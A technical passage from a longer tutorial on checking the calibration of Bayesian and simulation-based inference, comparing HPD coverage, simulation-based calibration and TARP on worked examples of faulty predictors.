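5. For each level c, compute the proportion of cases in which k is less than c(M + 1), and plot it against c.

With 99 draws, a case counts as covered at the 90% level if fewer than 90 of them have a higher density than the truth.

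For an exact predictor, s is uniform between 0 and 1, because the ranking argument holds for any test quantity, including the density q(y|x). *Validation of Bayesian posterior distributions using a multidimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (2014) proves this by a change of variables and notes that the result does not depend on the form of the distribution. However, the density must differ from point to point, because under a flat distribution every region of the right size qualifies equally as a highest-density region.

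The plot for an exact predictor is the diagonal, apart from chance variation. A curve below the diagonal means the regions contain the truth less often than stated, so the predictor is overconfident on average. A curve above it means the predictor is underconfident, often called "conservative" in the literature on simulators. *Converting High-Dimensional Regression to High-Dimensional Conditional Density Estimation* (2017) adds a 95% confidence interval at each level, based on the binomial distribution. With 500 cases, the interval at the 90% level extends about 2.6 percentage points on either side.

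In step 3, the pseudocode printed by Lemos and colleagues counts the draws with a lower density, which contradicts their lemma. Following it literally would mean plotting 1 − C(1 − c) instead of the coverage C(c), which would make overconfident predictors look underconfident. NARROW, for example, would appear to cover 95% at the 90% level.

### The faulty predictors with one outcome

When a predictive distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the HPD region and the central interval are the same. The share s is then |2U − 1|, where U is the PIT value, so HPD coverage folds the PIT histogram in half and doesn't show whether the true value was above or below the center of the prediction.

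| Predictor | Coverage at 50% level | Coverage at 90% level | Truths below the predicted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| NARROW | 26% | 59% | 50% |
| Right centre, standard deviation 11% too small | 45% | 86% | 50% |
| SHIFTED | 45% | 86% | 69% |
| SHIFTED, widened by 12% | 50% | 90% | 69% |
| PRIOR-ONLY | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The check detects NARROW easily. It also detects SHIFTED, but the result is misleading because a bias of half a standard deviation produces almost the same curve as a slightly narrow, correctly centred prediction.

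A user who saw SHIFTED's 86% coverage might reasonably widen the predictions to correct it. Widening them by 12% brings coverage to within half a percentage point of the stated level at 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%, but the bias remains, since 69% of the truths still fall below the predicted median. With a single outcome, the PIT histogram is therefore worth checking as well, because SHIFTED's histogram slopes clearly both before and after the widening.

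### A wrong correlation

The advantage of HPD coverage is in joint predictions. Under WRONG CORRELATION, each outcome alone has exactly 50% coverage at the 50% level and 90% at the 90% level. The predictor reports the two outcomes as independent standard normals, so its joint HPD regions are discs centred on zero. The disc at level c has radius √(−2·log(1 − c)), which is 1.18 at the 50% level and 2.15 at the 90% level.

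The true pairs have a correlation of 0.8, so they lie in a narrow ellipse along the line y₁ = y₂. Their variance is 1.8 along that line and 0.2 across it. The squared distance of a true pair from zero is therefore 1.8A² + 0.2B², where A and B are independent standard normal variables. Numerical integration gives the probability that this falls within each disc:

| Stated level | 10% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
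|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint coverage | 15% | 58% | 80% | 88% | 93% | 97% |

The curve starts above the diagonal and crosses it at about the 81% level. Small discs contain too many of the true pairs because the true distribution concentrates the same probability in a narrower shape, which makes its density near the centre 1.67 times the predicted density. Large discs contain too few because the true pairs spread farther along the line y₁ = y₂ than predicted. The predictor would therefore look underconfident if checked only at the 50% level and overconfident if checked only at the 90% level. Resizing the regions would not help, since their shape is wrong.

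Deistler and colleagues recommend the check for catching wrong correlations of this kind but warn that it cannot identify which parameter or relationship is wrong. A different error can produce exactly the same curve. Suppose two outcomes are independent with unit variances, and the predictor correctly reports them as independent but gives their variances as 0.56 and 5. The share s then has the same distribution as for WRONG CORRELATION.

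Errors in different parameters can also offset each other, a problem that Leonte, Huser and Veraart (2026) raise about their own models in *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes*. If the predictor's standard deviations for those two independent outcomes are 20% too small and 50% too large, joint coverage is 54% at the 50% level and 89% at the 90% level, although the separate 90% intervals cover 81% and 99%. Leonte and colleagues therefore build an HPD region for one parameter at a time, given the data and the parameters before it. This method resembles Rosenblatt's sequence of PIT values and also requires the conditional distributions.

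### Faults that leave the curve on the diagonal

PRIOR-ONLY passes at every level. It reports the prior for every input, so its region at level c is always the same set. The proportion of true values that fall in this set is the set's prior probability, which is c by the definition of the region. This holds in any number of dimensions.

The errors are visible when we look at each input separately. PRIOR-ONLY's 90% region runs from −1.64 to 1.64, and it contains the truth 98% of the time at x = 0 but 82% at x = 2. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure in which these errors cannot cancel. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the region's true and stated probabilities at each input, averaged over inputs. The divergence is zero only if the two probabilities agree. For PRIOR-ONLY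 at the 90% level, the divergence is 0.051 at x = 0 and 0.030 at x = 2, so the average is positive. We do not know the true probability at a given input, so Laplante and colleagues estimate a related measure by density-ratio estimation, which adds its own errors.

A predictor can also be biased in every case and still have perfect HPD coverage. Lemos and colleagues construct an example in which the true θ is uniform between −5 and 5 and the prediction is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They shift its centre from θ towards zero until the HPD region with its edge at θ contains a fraction |θ|/5 of the predicted probability. With σ = 0.1, the prediction for θ = 2.5 is centred on 2.43 and the fraction is 50%, while for θ = 4 the centre is 3.87 and the fraction is 80%. These fractions are uniform between 0 and 1 because θ is uniform between −5 and 5, so the coverage curve is exactly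 the diagonal.

The PIT also misses this bias. The PIT value is (θ + 5)/10, which is also uniform, so recording the direction of the error, which HPD coverage discards, would not have helped here. TARP detects the bias because it measures distance from reference points elsewhere in the parameter space. The example is artificial, since the predictor's centre is computed from the true answer, but it shows that correct HPD coverage does not in general imply an accurate predictor. *Implicit Likelihood Inference of Reionization Parameters from the 21 cm Power Spectrum* (2022), which applies the HPD check in cosmology, treats uniform HPD values as necessary but not sufficient.

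### The need for a density, and the choice of scale

This check requires both draws and the predicted density at each draw and at the truth. The density can be unnormalised, since a factor that is the same for all answers to one case does not change their order. Normalizing flows, neural networks that turn a simple distribution into a complicated one by invertible steps, provide both draws and densities with little computation. Diffusion models can provide densities with more computation, and generative adversarial networks provide only draws. Lemos and colleagues found HPD coverage intractable when reconstructing images of distant galaxies with 256 unknown pixel values, which was part of their reason for developing TARP.

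If a predictor provides draws but no density, one can estimate the density from the draws, for example by kernel density estimation, but errors in the estimate will also affect the highest-density regions.

The regions also depend on the scale used for the answer. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) points out that a transformed HPD region is generally not an HPD region on the new scale unless the transformation is linear. Stretching part of the scale lowers the density there and so changes how the answers rank by density. Suppose a predictor reports that the logarithm of a mass follows N(0, 1). The 90% HPD region for the logarithm corresponds to masses from 0.19 to 5.18, but the 90% HPD region for the mass itself runs from 0.04 to 3.61.

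Both regions have 90% coverage for an exact predictor, but for a faulty one the result can depend on the scale. If the true logarithm follows N(−0.5, 1), the prediction is too high in the same way as SHIFTED. The region for the logarithm then covers 86% of the truths and the region for the mass covers 96%, so the same predictor looks overconfident on one scale and underconfident on the other. If the prediction is too low by the same amount, the coverages are 86% and 78%, respectively. PIT values and central intervals avoid this problem because an increasing transformation preserves the order of the answers. The scale should therefore be chosen before the check, and should preferably be the one on which people will use the regions.

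### Evidence of overconfidence in neural estimators

*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2021) made HPD coverage prominent in simulation-based inference. Hermans and colleagues argued that scientists should worry more about overconfidence than underconfidence, because a region that is too small can exclude the true value and misdirect research, while one that is too large only fails to exclude some wrong values. Measures of distance from the true distribution do not distinguish the two errors. In their illustration, a classifier could tell an overconfident approximation from the true distribution just as well as it could a conservative one.

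They tested seven algorithms on seven problems, including a queue, an epidemic on a grid, a predator–prey model and the masses of colliding black holes, using between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations for training. Two of the algorithms, neural posterior estimation and neural ratio estimation, are amortized, meaning that one trained network handles any observation. The first trains a network to output the distribution of θ given x. The second trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of θ and x from shuffled ones, and derives the distribution from the classifier's output. The other five algorithms fit a distribution for one observation at a time, most of them over several rounds in which earlier results determine where to simulate next.

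For the amortized algorithms, Hermans and colleagues trained five networks at each budget and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations. For the non-amortized algorithms, they had to repeat the whole procedure for each of 300 observations. This took about 2,800 days of processor time on average, compared with 200 for an amortized algorithm, and required too much computation on some problems. The repeated runs also evaluate the fitting procedure rather than the particular distribution a scientist would use.

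Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was generally worse with few simulations and in the algorithms that fit one observation at a time, but running many simulations did not guarantee good coverage. Averaging the distributions from five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than a single network had on average, although the result could still be overconfident. Hermans and colleagues tested problems with at most three parameters because they computed the regions on a grid, which takes exponentially more computation as parameters are added. They expected similar or worse results with more parameters but did not test this.

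High coverage alone is a poor target because PRIOR-ONLY would achieve it. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the expected information gain, the average of log q(θ|x) − log p(θ), where p(θ) is the prior density. In the running example, this is 0.35 for the exact predictor, 0.22 for SHIFTED, 0 for PRIOR-ONLY and −0.46 for NARROW. By this measure, NARROW is worse than PRIOR-ONLY, which ignores the data.

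A simple repair is to use whichever stated level has the desired coverage. For 90% coverage, this would be the 99.9% region for NARROW and the 93% region for SHIFTED, though SHIFTED's region would still be biased.

Later work has tried to prevent overconfidence during training. Delaunoy's thesis, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2024), develops a method called balancing. For a ratio-estimating classifier, balancing adds a penalty when the average outputs on matching pairs and on shuffled pairs don't sum to 1, as they would for the ideal classifier. Delaunoy found that balanced algorithms were often close to calibrated or underconfident. For simulators that need too much computation to run many times, he used Bayesian neural networks, which average over many settings of the network's weights.

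Laplante and colleagues compared several remedies on four standard problems, with 500 test cases each. Ordinary neural posterior estimation was overconfident on two of them, including the predator–prey model, even with more simulations. The balanced version was conservative on some problems and overconfident on others when simulations were scarce. Their method trains the network against the worst case among data distributions close to the simulated one. Its coverage was conservative or nearly correct, except for slight overconfidence on the predator–prey model at 1,024 simulations. It also had the best logarithmic scores overall. In a cosmological application with 900 training simulations, ordinary estimation was severely overconfident and the new method came closest to nominal coverage, though the test used only 100 cases.

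Overconfidence is particularly harmful when an algorithm works in rounds, because a region excluded in one round may never be simulated again. *Simulation-based inference for neutron star pulse profile modeling* (2026) uses such an algorithm and recommends checking HPD coverage after every round, especially at the highest credibility levels. The check takes little compute in this case because the predictor is a normalizing flow.

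Average coverage can also hide which parameter values are poorly covered. *Simulation-based cosmological inference from optically-selected galaxy clusters with Capish* (2026) measured coverage on 60,000 simulations and found overconfidence, which it traced to parameters near the edge of the prior. It proposes training on a wide prior and testing on a narrower one inside it. This avoids the edge, but coverage is guaranteed to follow the diagonal only when the test parameters come from the prior that the predictor assumes. In the running example, the exact predictor's 90% regions contain the truth in 98% of cases with θ = 0 and 63% of cases with θ = 2. A test on a narrower prior is safe only if the data are informative enough for the prior to make little difference.

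## Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests a Bayesian inference program using only its draws. An HPD coverage check also requires a density, which many of these programs don't provide. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the most common inference method, produces draws by a random walk that, if run long enough, visits each region of parameter values in proportion to its probability.

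A simulator draws a true parameter θ* from the prior and then draws data x given θ*. The algorithm under test receives only x and returns M draws from its predictive distribution q(θ|x). We rank θ* among these M draws, then repeat the procedure for many new values of θ*.

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) uses the model of our running example to show that a single simulated case proves little. Suppose the true θ is 0 and the thermometer reads 2.1. The exact predictor gives N(1.05, 0.5), which puts the truth 1.5 standard deviations from the centre. (Talts and colleagues say more than two, because they treat the variance of 0.5 as a standard deviation.) A program that mistakenly uses a variance of 10 for both the prior and the noise gives N(1.05, 5), which puts the truth only 0.5 standard deviations from the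 centre, so the faulty program looks better on this case.

### Why a correct draw and the truth are interchangeable

The simulator produces θ* and x with joint density p(θ*)·p(x|θ*). By Bayes' rule, this equals p(x)·p(θ*|x), where p(x) is the overall density of the data and p(θ*|x) is the exact posterior, the distribution of the parameter given the data. If θ is a draw from the exact posterior, the joint density of all three quantities is

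p(θ*) · p(x|θ*) · p(θ|x) = p(x) · p(θ*|x) · p(θ|x).

The right-hand side stays the same if we swap θ* and θ. Given x, the truth and the draw are therefore independent and have the same distribution, even though the simulator generated the truth before the data. The same holds for M independent draws, so every rank from 0 to M has probability 1/(M + 1) for any test quantity f(θ, x). We don't need to know the exact posterior. *Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter in the guide to Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, describes this property as Bayesian inference being calibrated by construction.

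The version of the algorithm in Modrák and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Draw θ* from the prior and run the simulator to get x.
2. Give x to the algorithm under test and collect M draws. MCMC draws must be far enough apart in the walk to be nearly independent.
3. Compute the test quantity f for the truth and for each draw.
4. Count the draws whose value is lower than the truth's, and call this L. Count the draws whose value equals the truth's, and call this E.
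5. Pick a whole number K from 0 to E, each with equal probability, and record L + K as the rank.
6. Repeat with new truths, and compare the ranks with a uniform distribution on 0 to M.

Ties matter when the parameter is discrete. Suppose θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability given x, and we take one exact draw. The draw is lower than the truth in 25% of cases, so without tie-breaking the rank would be 0 in the other 75%. The draw and the truth tie half the time, and step 5 raises half of those ranks to 1, so each rank correctly occurs 50% of the time.

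### From quantiles to ranks

Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, proposed the check as a way to find bugs. They computed the share of draws below the truth, converted it to a standard normal value with Φ⁻¹, and summed the squares over all simulated data sets, which should give a chi-squared distribution. They used squares because faulty software sometimes produced U-shaped distributions of these shares, and the corresponding normal values can still average zero.

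"Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles" tests the method on working programs with planted errors, using 20 simulations for each. In a model of grouped data, one faulty program used the total number of observations instead of the number in each group, and every test statistic was extreme. Another used a prior variance of 5 instead of 25 for the overall mean, and only the statistics involving that mean were extreme, which pointed to the faulty line. In a model of repeated blood measurements, a program that used time cubed instead of time squared gave a p-value of 7 × 10⁻²⁹ for the affected parameters, after correction for multiple tests.

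However, their theorem holds only as the number of draws goes to infinity. With 99 exact draws, the truth lies below or above all of them in 2% of cases, so the share is 0 or 1 and Φ⁻¹ is infinite. *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, explains that the result requires exactly computed quantiles. When Talts and colleagues applied the 2006 procedure to a linear regression that Stan fits very accurately, the histogram suggested serious errors that did not exist. They replaced the quantile with the rank, which is exactly uniform for any number of independent draws.

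They then used the new procedure to check several real algorithms. Automatic differentiation variational inference (ADVI), which approximates the posterior by a simpler distribution, gave a badly wrong posterior for the slope in the same regression. In a standard model that combines effect estimates from eight schools, MCMC gave biased draws of the variation between schools when the model was written in one form, but passed the check with an equivalent form. INLA, a fast approximation, produced slightly too many low ranks over 1,000 simulations when applied to a map of HIV prevalence in Kenya.

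In 2023, Modrák and colleagues added random tie-breaking and data-dependent test quantities to simulation-based calibration. They call the method "simulation-based calibration checking" because it measures miscalibration without correcting it.

When the test quantity is the parameter itself, SBC is a PIT check that uses draws in place of the cumulative distribution. Let U be the PIT value F(θ*|x). Each draw falls below the truth with probability U, so the rank has a binomial distribution with M trials and success probability U, and rank/M is an estimate of U. For a reading of 2 and a true θ of 1.5, the exact predictor's PIT value is 0.76, and 99 draws give a rank of about 75, with a standard deviation of 4. If h(u) is the density of the PIT values over all cases, then

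P(rank = r) = ∫₀¹ C(M, r) · uʳ · (1 − u)ᴹ⁻ʳ · h(u) du,

where C(M, r) is the number of ways to choose r draws from M. If h(u) = 1 for every u, this equals 1/(M + 1) for every r. Otherwise, the rank histogram is a blurred version of the PIT histogram, with the same slopes, humps and U shapes.

With very few draws, the blurring can hide a fault completely. For NARROW, a single draw is below the truth in 50% of cases, as it would be for a calibrated predictor. With two draws, the truth lies between them in 20% of cases instead of 33%, so two draws are enough to reveal the fault if there are many simulations. Modrák and colleagues prove that a predictor with uniform PIT values has uniform ranks for every M, and that a predictor whose ranks become uniform as M grows has uniform PIT values.

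### What a failure or a pass can mean

SBC compares the simulator with the combination of model code and sampling algorithm. Non-uniform ranks show that at least one of the three does not match the others, but not which one. A failure points to the algorithm if we trust the simulator and the model code, or to the model code if we trust the simulator and the algorithm. *Simulation-based calibration*, another post on Gelman's blog, says that people originally presented SBC as a test of algorithms, but in practice more often want to test their model code.

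Cook and colleagues assume the simulator is correct because it is easier to program than the predictor, though they accept that it may have bugs. Suppose the simulator in the running example should add noise with variance 1 but adds noise with variance 4. The exact predictor for the intended model still gives N(x/2, 1/2). Its errors have variance 1.25 instead of 0.5, so its 90% intervals contain the truth in only 70% of cases, and the histogram is U-shaped. The predictor looks overconfident, although the error is in the simulator.

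Suppose the simulator does what we intended, but the real thermometer has a noise variance of 4. The simulator and the predictor share a wrong assumption, so the ranks are uniform and SBC passes. In real use, the 90% intervals would contain the temperature 70% of the time. Running more simulations cannot reveal this, because SBC never uses a real measurement. Talts and colleagues therefore recommend combining SBC with posterior predictive checks, which simulate new data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data.

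SBC also requires a new set of draws for every simulated data set, so with MCMC the model must be refitted each time. The fits are independent, so they can run in parallel. Talts and colleagues' examples took at most a few hours on computing clusters.

### Choosing the test quantity

Most people rank each parameter separately, which is the default in sbi, a Python toolkit for simulation-based inference. PRIOR-ONLY passes this check because the truth and the draws all come from the prior. WRONG CORRELATION also passes because its predicted distribution for each individual outcome is exact.

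A wrong correlation is easy to detect with a function of both outcomes. Cook and colleagues recommend ranking the products of parameters that are dependent in the prior. For WRONG CORRELATION, the true pair has a correlation of 0.8 and the draws have none, so the true product y₁y₂ exceeds a draw's product in 71% of cases instead of 50%.

PRIOR-ONLY passes SBC for every test quantity that depends only on the parameters, including products of parameters. Cook and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not detect this fault, and several later papers treated it as an inherent limit of SBC. Modrák and colleagues show that SBC can detect the fault if the test quantity also depends on the data.

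The likelihood p(x|θ), the density of the observed data given the parameter, is such a quantity. In the running example, it is larger the closer θ is to the reading x. The truth θ* therefore has a higher likelihood than a draw θ if |x − θ*| < |x − θ|. Squaring both sides and rearranging turns this into the condition

(θ* − θ) · (2x − θ* − θ) > 0,

so the truth wins when the two factors have the same sign. Write A for the first factor and e for the noise x − θ*. The second factor is then A + 2e. For PRIOR-ONLY, θ* and θ are independent draws from N(0, 1), so A has variance 2. The noise is independent of both, so A + 2e has variance 2 + 4 = 6, and its covariance with A is 2. The correlation between the factors is 2/√12 = 0.577.

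Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. With ρ = 0.577, this is 0.5 + 0.6155/3.1416 = 0.696. The true value ranks above a PRIOR-ONLY draw in 69.6% of cases, compared with 50% for an exact predictor. With 99 draws, the average rank would be 68.9 instead of 49.5.

Ranking by θ misses the fault because errors at high and low readings cancel. The true θ exceeds a PRIOR-ONLY draw in 79% of cases at x = 2 and in 21% at x = −2. When we rank by likelihood, the true θ ranks above the draw in 79% of cases at both readings and in 61% at x = 0, so the errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel.

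Many simulators cannot evaluate their own likelihood, but a cruder quantity may work. Ranking by the product θ·x reverses the order of the parameters when the reading is negative, which also stops the errors from cancelling. The table gives the share of cases in which the truth has a higher value than a draw:

| Predictor | Ranked by θ | Ranked by likelihood | Ranked by θ·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 50% | 50% | 50% |
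| NARROW | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| SHIFTED | 36% | 52% | 50% |
| PRIOR-ONLY | 50% | 70% | 67% |

NARROW has a share of 50% in the first column, but its histogram is U-shaped, so ranking by θ still detects it. SHIFTED's share moves by 14 percentage points when ranking by θ and by only 2 when ranking by the likelihood, which is a good reason to keep ranking by θ. Modrák and colleagues recommend using each parameter and the joint likelihood of all the data by default, perhaps with a few quantities chosen for the problem. Each additional quantity raises the risk of a false alarm.

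A test quantity can formally depend on the data and still fail to detect PRIOR-ONLY. For example, the sbi toolkit lets users rank by the predicted density q(θ|x), which amounts to an HPD coverage check. PRIOR-ONLY passes this check because it predicts the same density over θ for every x.

### What the theorems establish

Modrák and colleagues show which wrong predictors pass SBC. If the predicted distribution of a test quantity is wrong but its ranks are uniform overall, the ranks must be non-uniform for some group of inputs, and opposite errors on other inputs must cancel this out. We could look for such groups by splitting the simulations by x, but each group would contain fewer cases and we would have to run more tests. A test quantity that reverses the order of θ for some inputs, as θ·x does, uses all the simulations at once.

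By another theorem, a predictor that ignores part of the data passes for every test quantity that depends only on the parameters and the part it uses, provided it is exact given that part. PRIOR-ONLY is the extreme case because it uses none of the data. The theorem also covers less obvious bugs, such as skipping one observation or rounding the data.

The strongest result is that one test quantity can detect any error: the density ratio p(θ|x)/q(θ|x), which is the exact density divided by the predicted one. Where this ratio is high, the predictor assigned too little probability, so the true value falls there more often than the draws do. The ranks therefore shift upwards at every input where the predictor is wrong, and errors at different inputs can't cancel out. The ranks are uniform only if the predictor is exact, apart from differences that have probability zero.

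We cannot use the density ratio in practice because it requires the exact posterior, but it explains why the likelihood works so well on PRIOR-ONLY. By Bayes' rule, p(θ|x)/p(θ) equals p(x|θ)/p(x), and p(x) is the same for every θ at a given x, so ranking by likelihood is the same as ranking by the density ratio for this fault. The two rankings differ for other faults, so the likelihood is not guaranteed to work as well on them.

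Applying a strictly increasing function to a test quantity does not change its ranks, so the likelihood and its logarithm give the same check. A function that rises in some places and falls in others can give a different check, even if it discards no information.

### Tests on a normal model and an ordered simplex

Modrák and colleagues tried these ideas on a model with two unknown means that have a prior correlation of 0.8. The data are a few noisy observations of both means, three unless stated otherwise. They gave the model several wrong posteriors and recorded when each test quantity revealed the error:

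| Fault | Each mean ranked separately | Joint likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the prior | passes | fails after a handful of simulations |
| Ignores 1 of 3 observations | passes | fails after about 20 simulations |
| Ignores 1 of 20 observations | passes | small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations |
| Omits the correlation | passes | fails before any other quantity tested |
| Errors cancel between high and low data | passes | fails only after many simulations |
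| Small random shift in each simulation | fails eventually | fails noticeably sooner |

Ignoring one of three observations makes the posterior variance 33% too large, but ignoring one of 20 makes it only 5% too large. The likelihood of the missing observation alone still revealed the 5% error fairly quickly, so it is worth adding if a program may be skipping data. The absolute value of a mean quickly revealed the cancelling errors. Modrák and colleagues had to construct those errors deliberately and could not find a plausible bug that would produce them.

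Their other study came from a discussion among Stan users about how to sample an ordered simplex, a list of increasing positive numbers that add up to 1. Stan has to build such a list from simpler variables, and this change of variables requires a correction factor called a Jacobian determinant. The study compared three constructions, using lists of four numbers and ten observations per data set. Two passed. The third had a plausible derivation but failed because one exponent in its correction factor was 3 instead of 4. Correcting the exponent made it pass.

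The smallest number in the list and the log prior density revealed the mistake soonest. The likelihood took longer because the error affected the prior, and ten observations provide little information about four proportions. The likelihood is still a useful default, but a user who suspects a particular part of the model should add a quantity that depends directly on that part. Modrák and colleagues think an informal look at the results would probably have missed the mistake, since the answers were only somewhat biased.

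Uniform ranks for each parameter are also weak evidence of how much we have learned from the data. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fitted a model of decision-making to infer an agent's beliefs, its utilities and how closely its choices follow expected utility. In 999 simulations, the ranks were consistent with uniformity for every kind of parameter, although the data barely narrowed the joint distribution of beliefs and utilities. Helzner points out that such a posterior may be perfectly calibrated. If the data contain little information, the exact posterior is close to the prior. PRIOR-ONLY, by contrast, is wrong because it ignores an informative thermometer reading.

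### The data-averaged posterior is a different check

Averaging the exact posterior over all simulated data sets gives back the prior, so we can pool one draw from each data set and compare the pooled draws with the prior. Modrák and colleagues use a coin with an unknown probability of heads to show that this check is different from SBC, though many papers describe SBC as a version of it. Talts and colleagues derive their method from it, the sbi guide lists it among the key ideas behind SBC, and a 2026 recalibration paper by Cai and colleagues gives it as the condition that SBC uses.

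In the running example, a predictor that reverses the sign of the reading reports N(−x/2, 1/2). Its centres have variance 1/2 across all readings and each prediction adds another 1/2, so the pooled draws follow the prior, N(0, 1). But its 90% intervals contain the truth in only 54% of cases, and SBC detects the fault easily. Conversely, the predictor N(x, 1) has uniform PIT values, so it passes SBC when we rank by θ, but its pooled draws have variance 3 instead of 1.

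Comparing the pooled draws with the prior checks marginal calibration, whereas ranking by θ checks probabilistic calibration. Confusing the two has led to false claims about SBC. One earlier paper stated that SBC could not detect an equal mixture of the prior and the exact posterior, because the mixture averages to the prior over simulated datasets. SBC can detect it in the running example, where the mixture's PIT values have 15% less variance than uniform values, which gives the rank histogram a slight hump.

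Using both checks may help, but Modrák and colleagues expect the benefit to be small because the faults that only the pooled comparison detects are mostly artificial. They also cite a proof that any predictor passing SBC for every function of the parameters must have the correct data-averaged posterior.

### Using SBC to correct a predictor

An approximate algorithm such as ADVI will almost always fail SBC if we run enough simulations, so its users need to know how large the error is and whether they can correct it. The post *Simulation-based calibration* suggested dividing the difference between the predicted mean and the truth by the predicted standard deviation. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, turn this measure into a correction.

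They simulate truths and data, run the approximate algorithm on each data set, and look for one factor k by which to stretch the draws around their mean. They then apply k to the draws for the real data. They choose k in one of two ways:

- *Coverage:* try many values of k and keep the one for which intervals of a chosen level, such as 90%, contain the truth at the stated rate.
- *Z-scores:* for each simulation, compute z = (truth − predicted mean)/(predicted standard deviation), and set k to the standard deviation of the z values.

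The coverage method can choose a different k for each level, while the z-score method gives one k for all levels. The z-score method also needs no search and is more stable for very wide or very narrow intervals.

Cai and colleagues first tested the methods on the model from our running example, with the posterior standard deviation set to a third of the correct value. The coverage method gave factors between 2.98 and 3.17, depending on the level, and the z-score method gave 3.08. After the z-score correction, the 95% intervals contained the truth in 95.1% of cases and the 50% intervals in 47.5%.

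They then corrected ADVI's estimate of the average effect in the eight-schools model, using 1,000 simulations. The z-score factor was 2.48, and the corrected 95% and 50% intervals had coverage of 95.8% and 50.5%. But the standard deviation from accurate MCMC was only about twice ADVI's. The factor had to be larger because ADVI's centres were also wrong, by amounts that varied between data sets. A single factor cannot correct the centres, so the corrected intervals reach the right average coverage only by being wider than the exact ones.

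The correction has the same limits on our faulty predictors. As with the PIT repair, it turns NARROW into the exact predictor and leaves PRIOR-ONLY unchanged. For SHIFTED, the z values have mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, so the z-score method changes nothing, while the coverage method applies the 12% widening and leaves the bias in place. Cai and colleagues also describe a version that moves the centre by the mean z value, which would correct SHIFTED completely.

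The factor is an average over the whole prior, which may include many parameter values that the real data rule out. Cai and colleagues show that drawing the truths from the posterior for the real data, to avoid those values, can make a correct answer wrong. Suppose the reading is 2, so the exact posterior is N(1, 1/2). Truths drawn from it average 1, and so do the new readings they generate. The exact predictor halves each new reading, so its centres average 0.5 and look 0.5 too low. The correction then moves the original centre from 1 to 1.5 and reduces the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61. The resulting 90% interval has a 75% chance of containing the truth.

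Simulation-based calibration (SBC) fails when the truths are drawn from the posterior but the predictor still assumes the original prior, because the truth and the predictor's draws then have different distributions given the data. Posterior SBC, a separate method, fixes this by using the posterior as the new prior both for drawing the truths and in the predictor.

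## TARP: coverage of regions around reference points

SBC requires only draws, but the user has to choose which functions of the parameters to rank, and a joint prediction of hundreds of parameters has very many possible functions. HPD coverage always ranks by density, which many generators of images and other high-dimensional samples cannot compute. Lemos and colleagues designed TARP for such predictors. It ranks parameter values by their distance from a reference point, so it requires draws and a distance measure but no density.

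### The procedure

1. Draw a true θ from the prior and run the simulator to get x.
2. Pick a reference point r in the parameter space. It may depend on x but not on the true θ.
3. Draw M values from q(·|x).
4. Take the ball around r that reaches exactly to the truth, and record f, the share of the draws inside it.
5. Repeat for N cases.
6. For each level c, plot the proportion of cases with f below c against c.

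TARP is SBC with the distance from r as the test quantity. For an exact predictor, f is therefore uniform, apart from the discreteness that comes from using a finite number of draws, and the curve is the diagonal. The condition in step 2 matters because the truth and the draws are interchangeable only given x. They would no longer be interchangeable if the reference point carried extra information about the truth.

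For a single case, the share of predicted probability inside the ball depends heavily on r. For example, the exact prediction for a reading of 2 is N(1, 1/2). Suppose the true θ is 1.5. With r = −1, the ball runs from −3.5 to 1.5 and holds 76% of the predicted probability, which is the PIT value. With r = 1, the centre of the prediction, it runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and holds 52%, which is the HPD share. With r = 2, the reading itself, it runs from 1.5 to 2.5 and holds 22%.

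Cosmologists often use TARP to check joint predictions. *Field-level inference under pressure* (2026), for example, tests predictions of four parameters together on 1,205 simulations, with a random reference point for each simulation.

### What the theorem guarantees

Lemos and colleagues prove that TARP can, in principle, establish that a predictor is exact. Suppose that the predicted density q(·|x) and the true density p(·|x) are continuous, and that q is positive wherever p is. Let r(x) assign a reference point to each input, and let the ball around r(x) have predicted probability c. If this ball contains the truth with probability c, averaged over inputs, for every level c and every function r, then q(·|x) = p(·|x). The regions don't have to be balls, as long as they shrink to the reference point as c goes to zero.

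The original proof varies r(x) and requires the coverage to stay the same, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Suppose the predicted density q differs from the true density p for some group of inputs. Both densities integrate to 1, so at each of those inputs there is a point where p is greater than q. We can choose that point as r(x), and any point as r(x) at the other inputs. Consider a small ball around r(x) with predicted probability c. Its true probability is about c·p/q, which is more than c, where q is wrong, and exactly c where q is right. The average coverage is therefore too high at small levels, because the errors all have the same sign and can't cancel.

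To apply this argument, we would have to know where p exceeds q, which is what we are trying to find out. In practice, the test takes reference points from one distribution and pools the results. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) defines a reference rule as a function that assigns one reference point to each input, and treats the original test as an average over random reference points. The theorem requires correct coverage for every rule separately, but the average can be correct even when the coverage for individual rules is not. *Coverage is not enough* (2026) adds that a pass also cannot guarantee accuracy because the numbers of simulations, draws and reference points are finite.

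### Why the curve bends differently from an HPD curve

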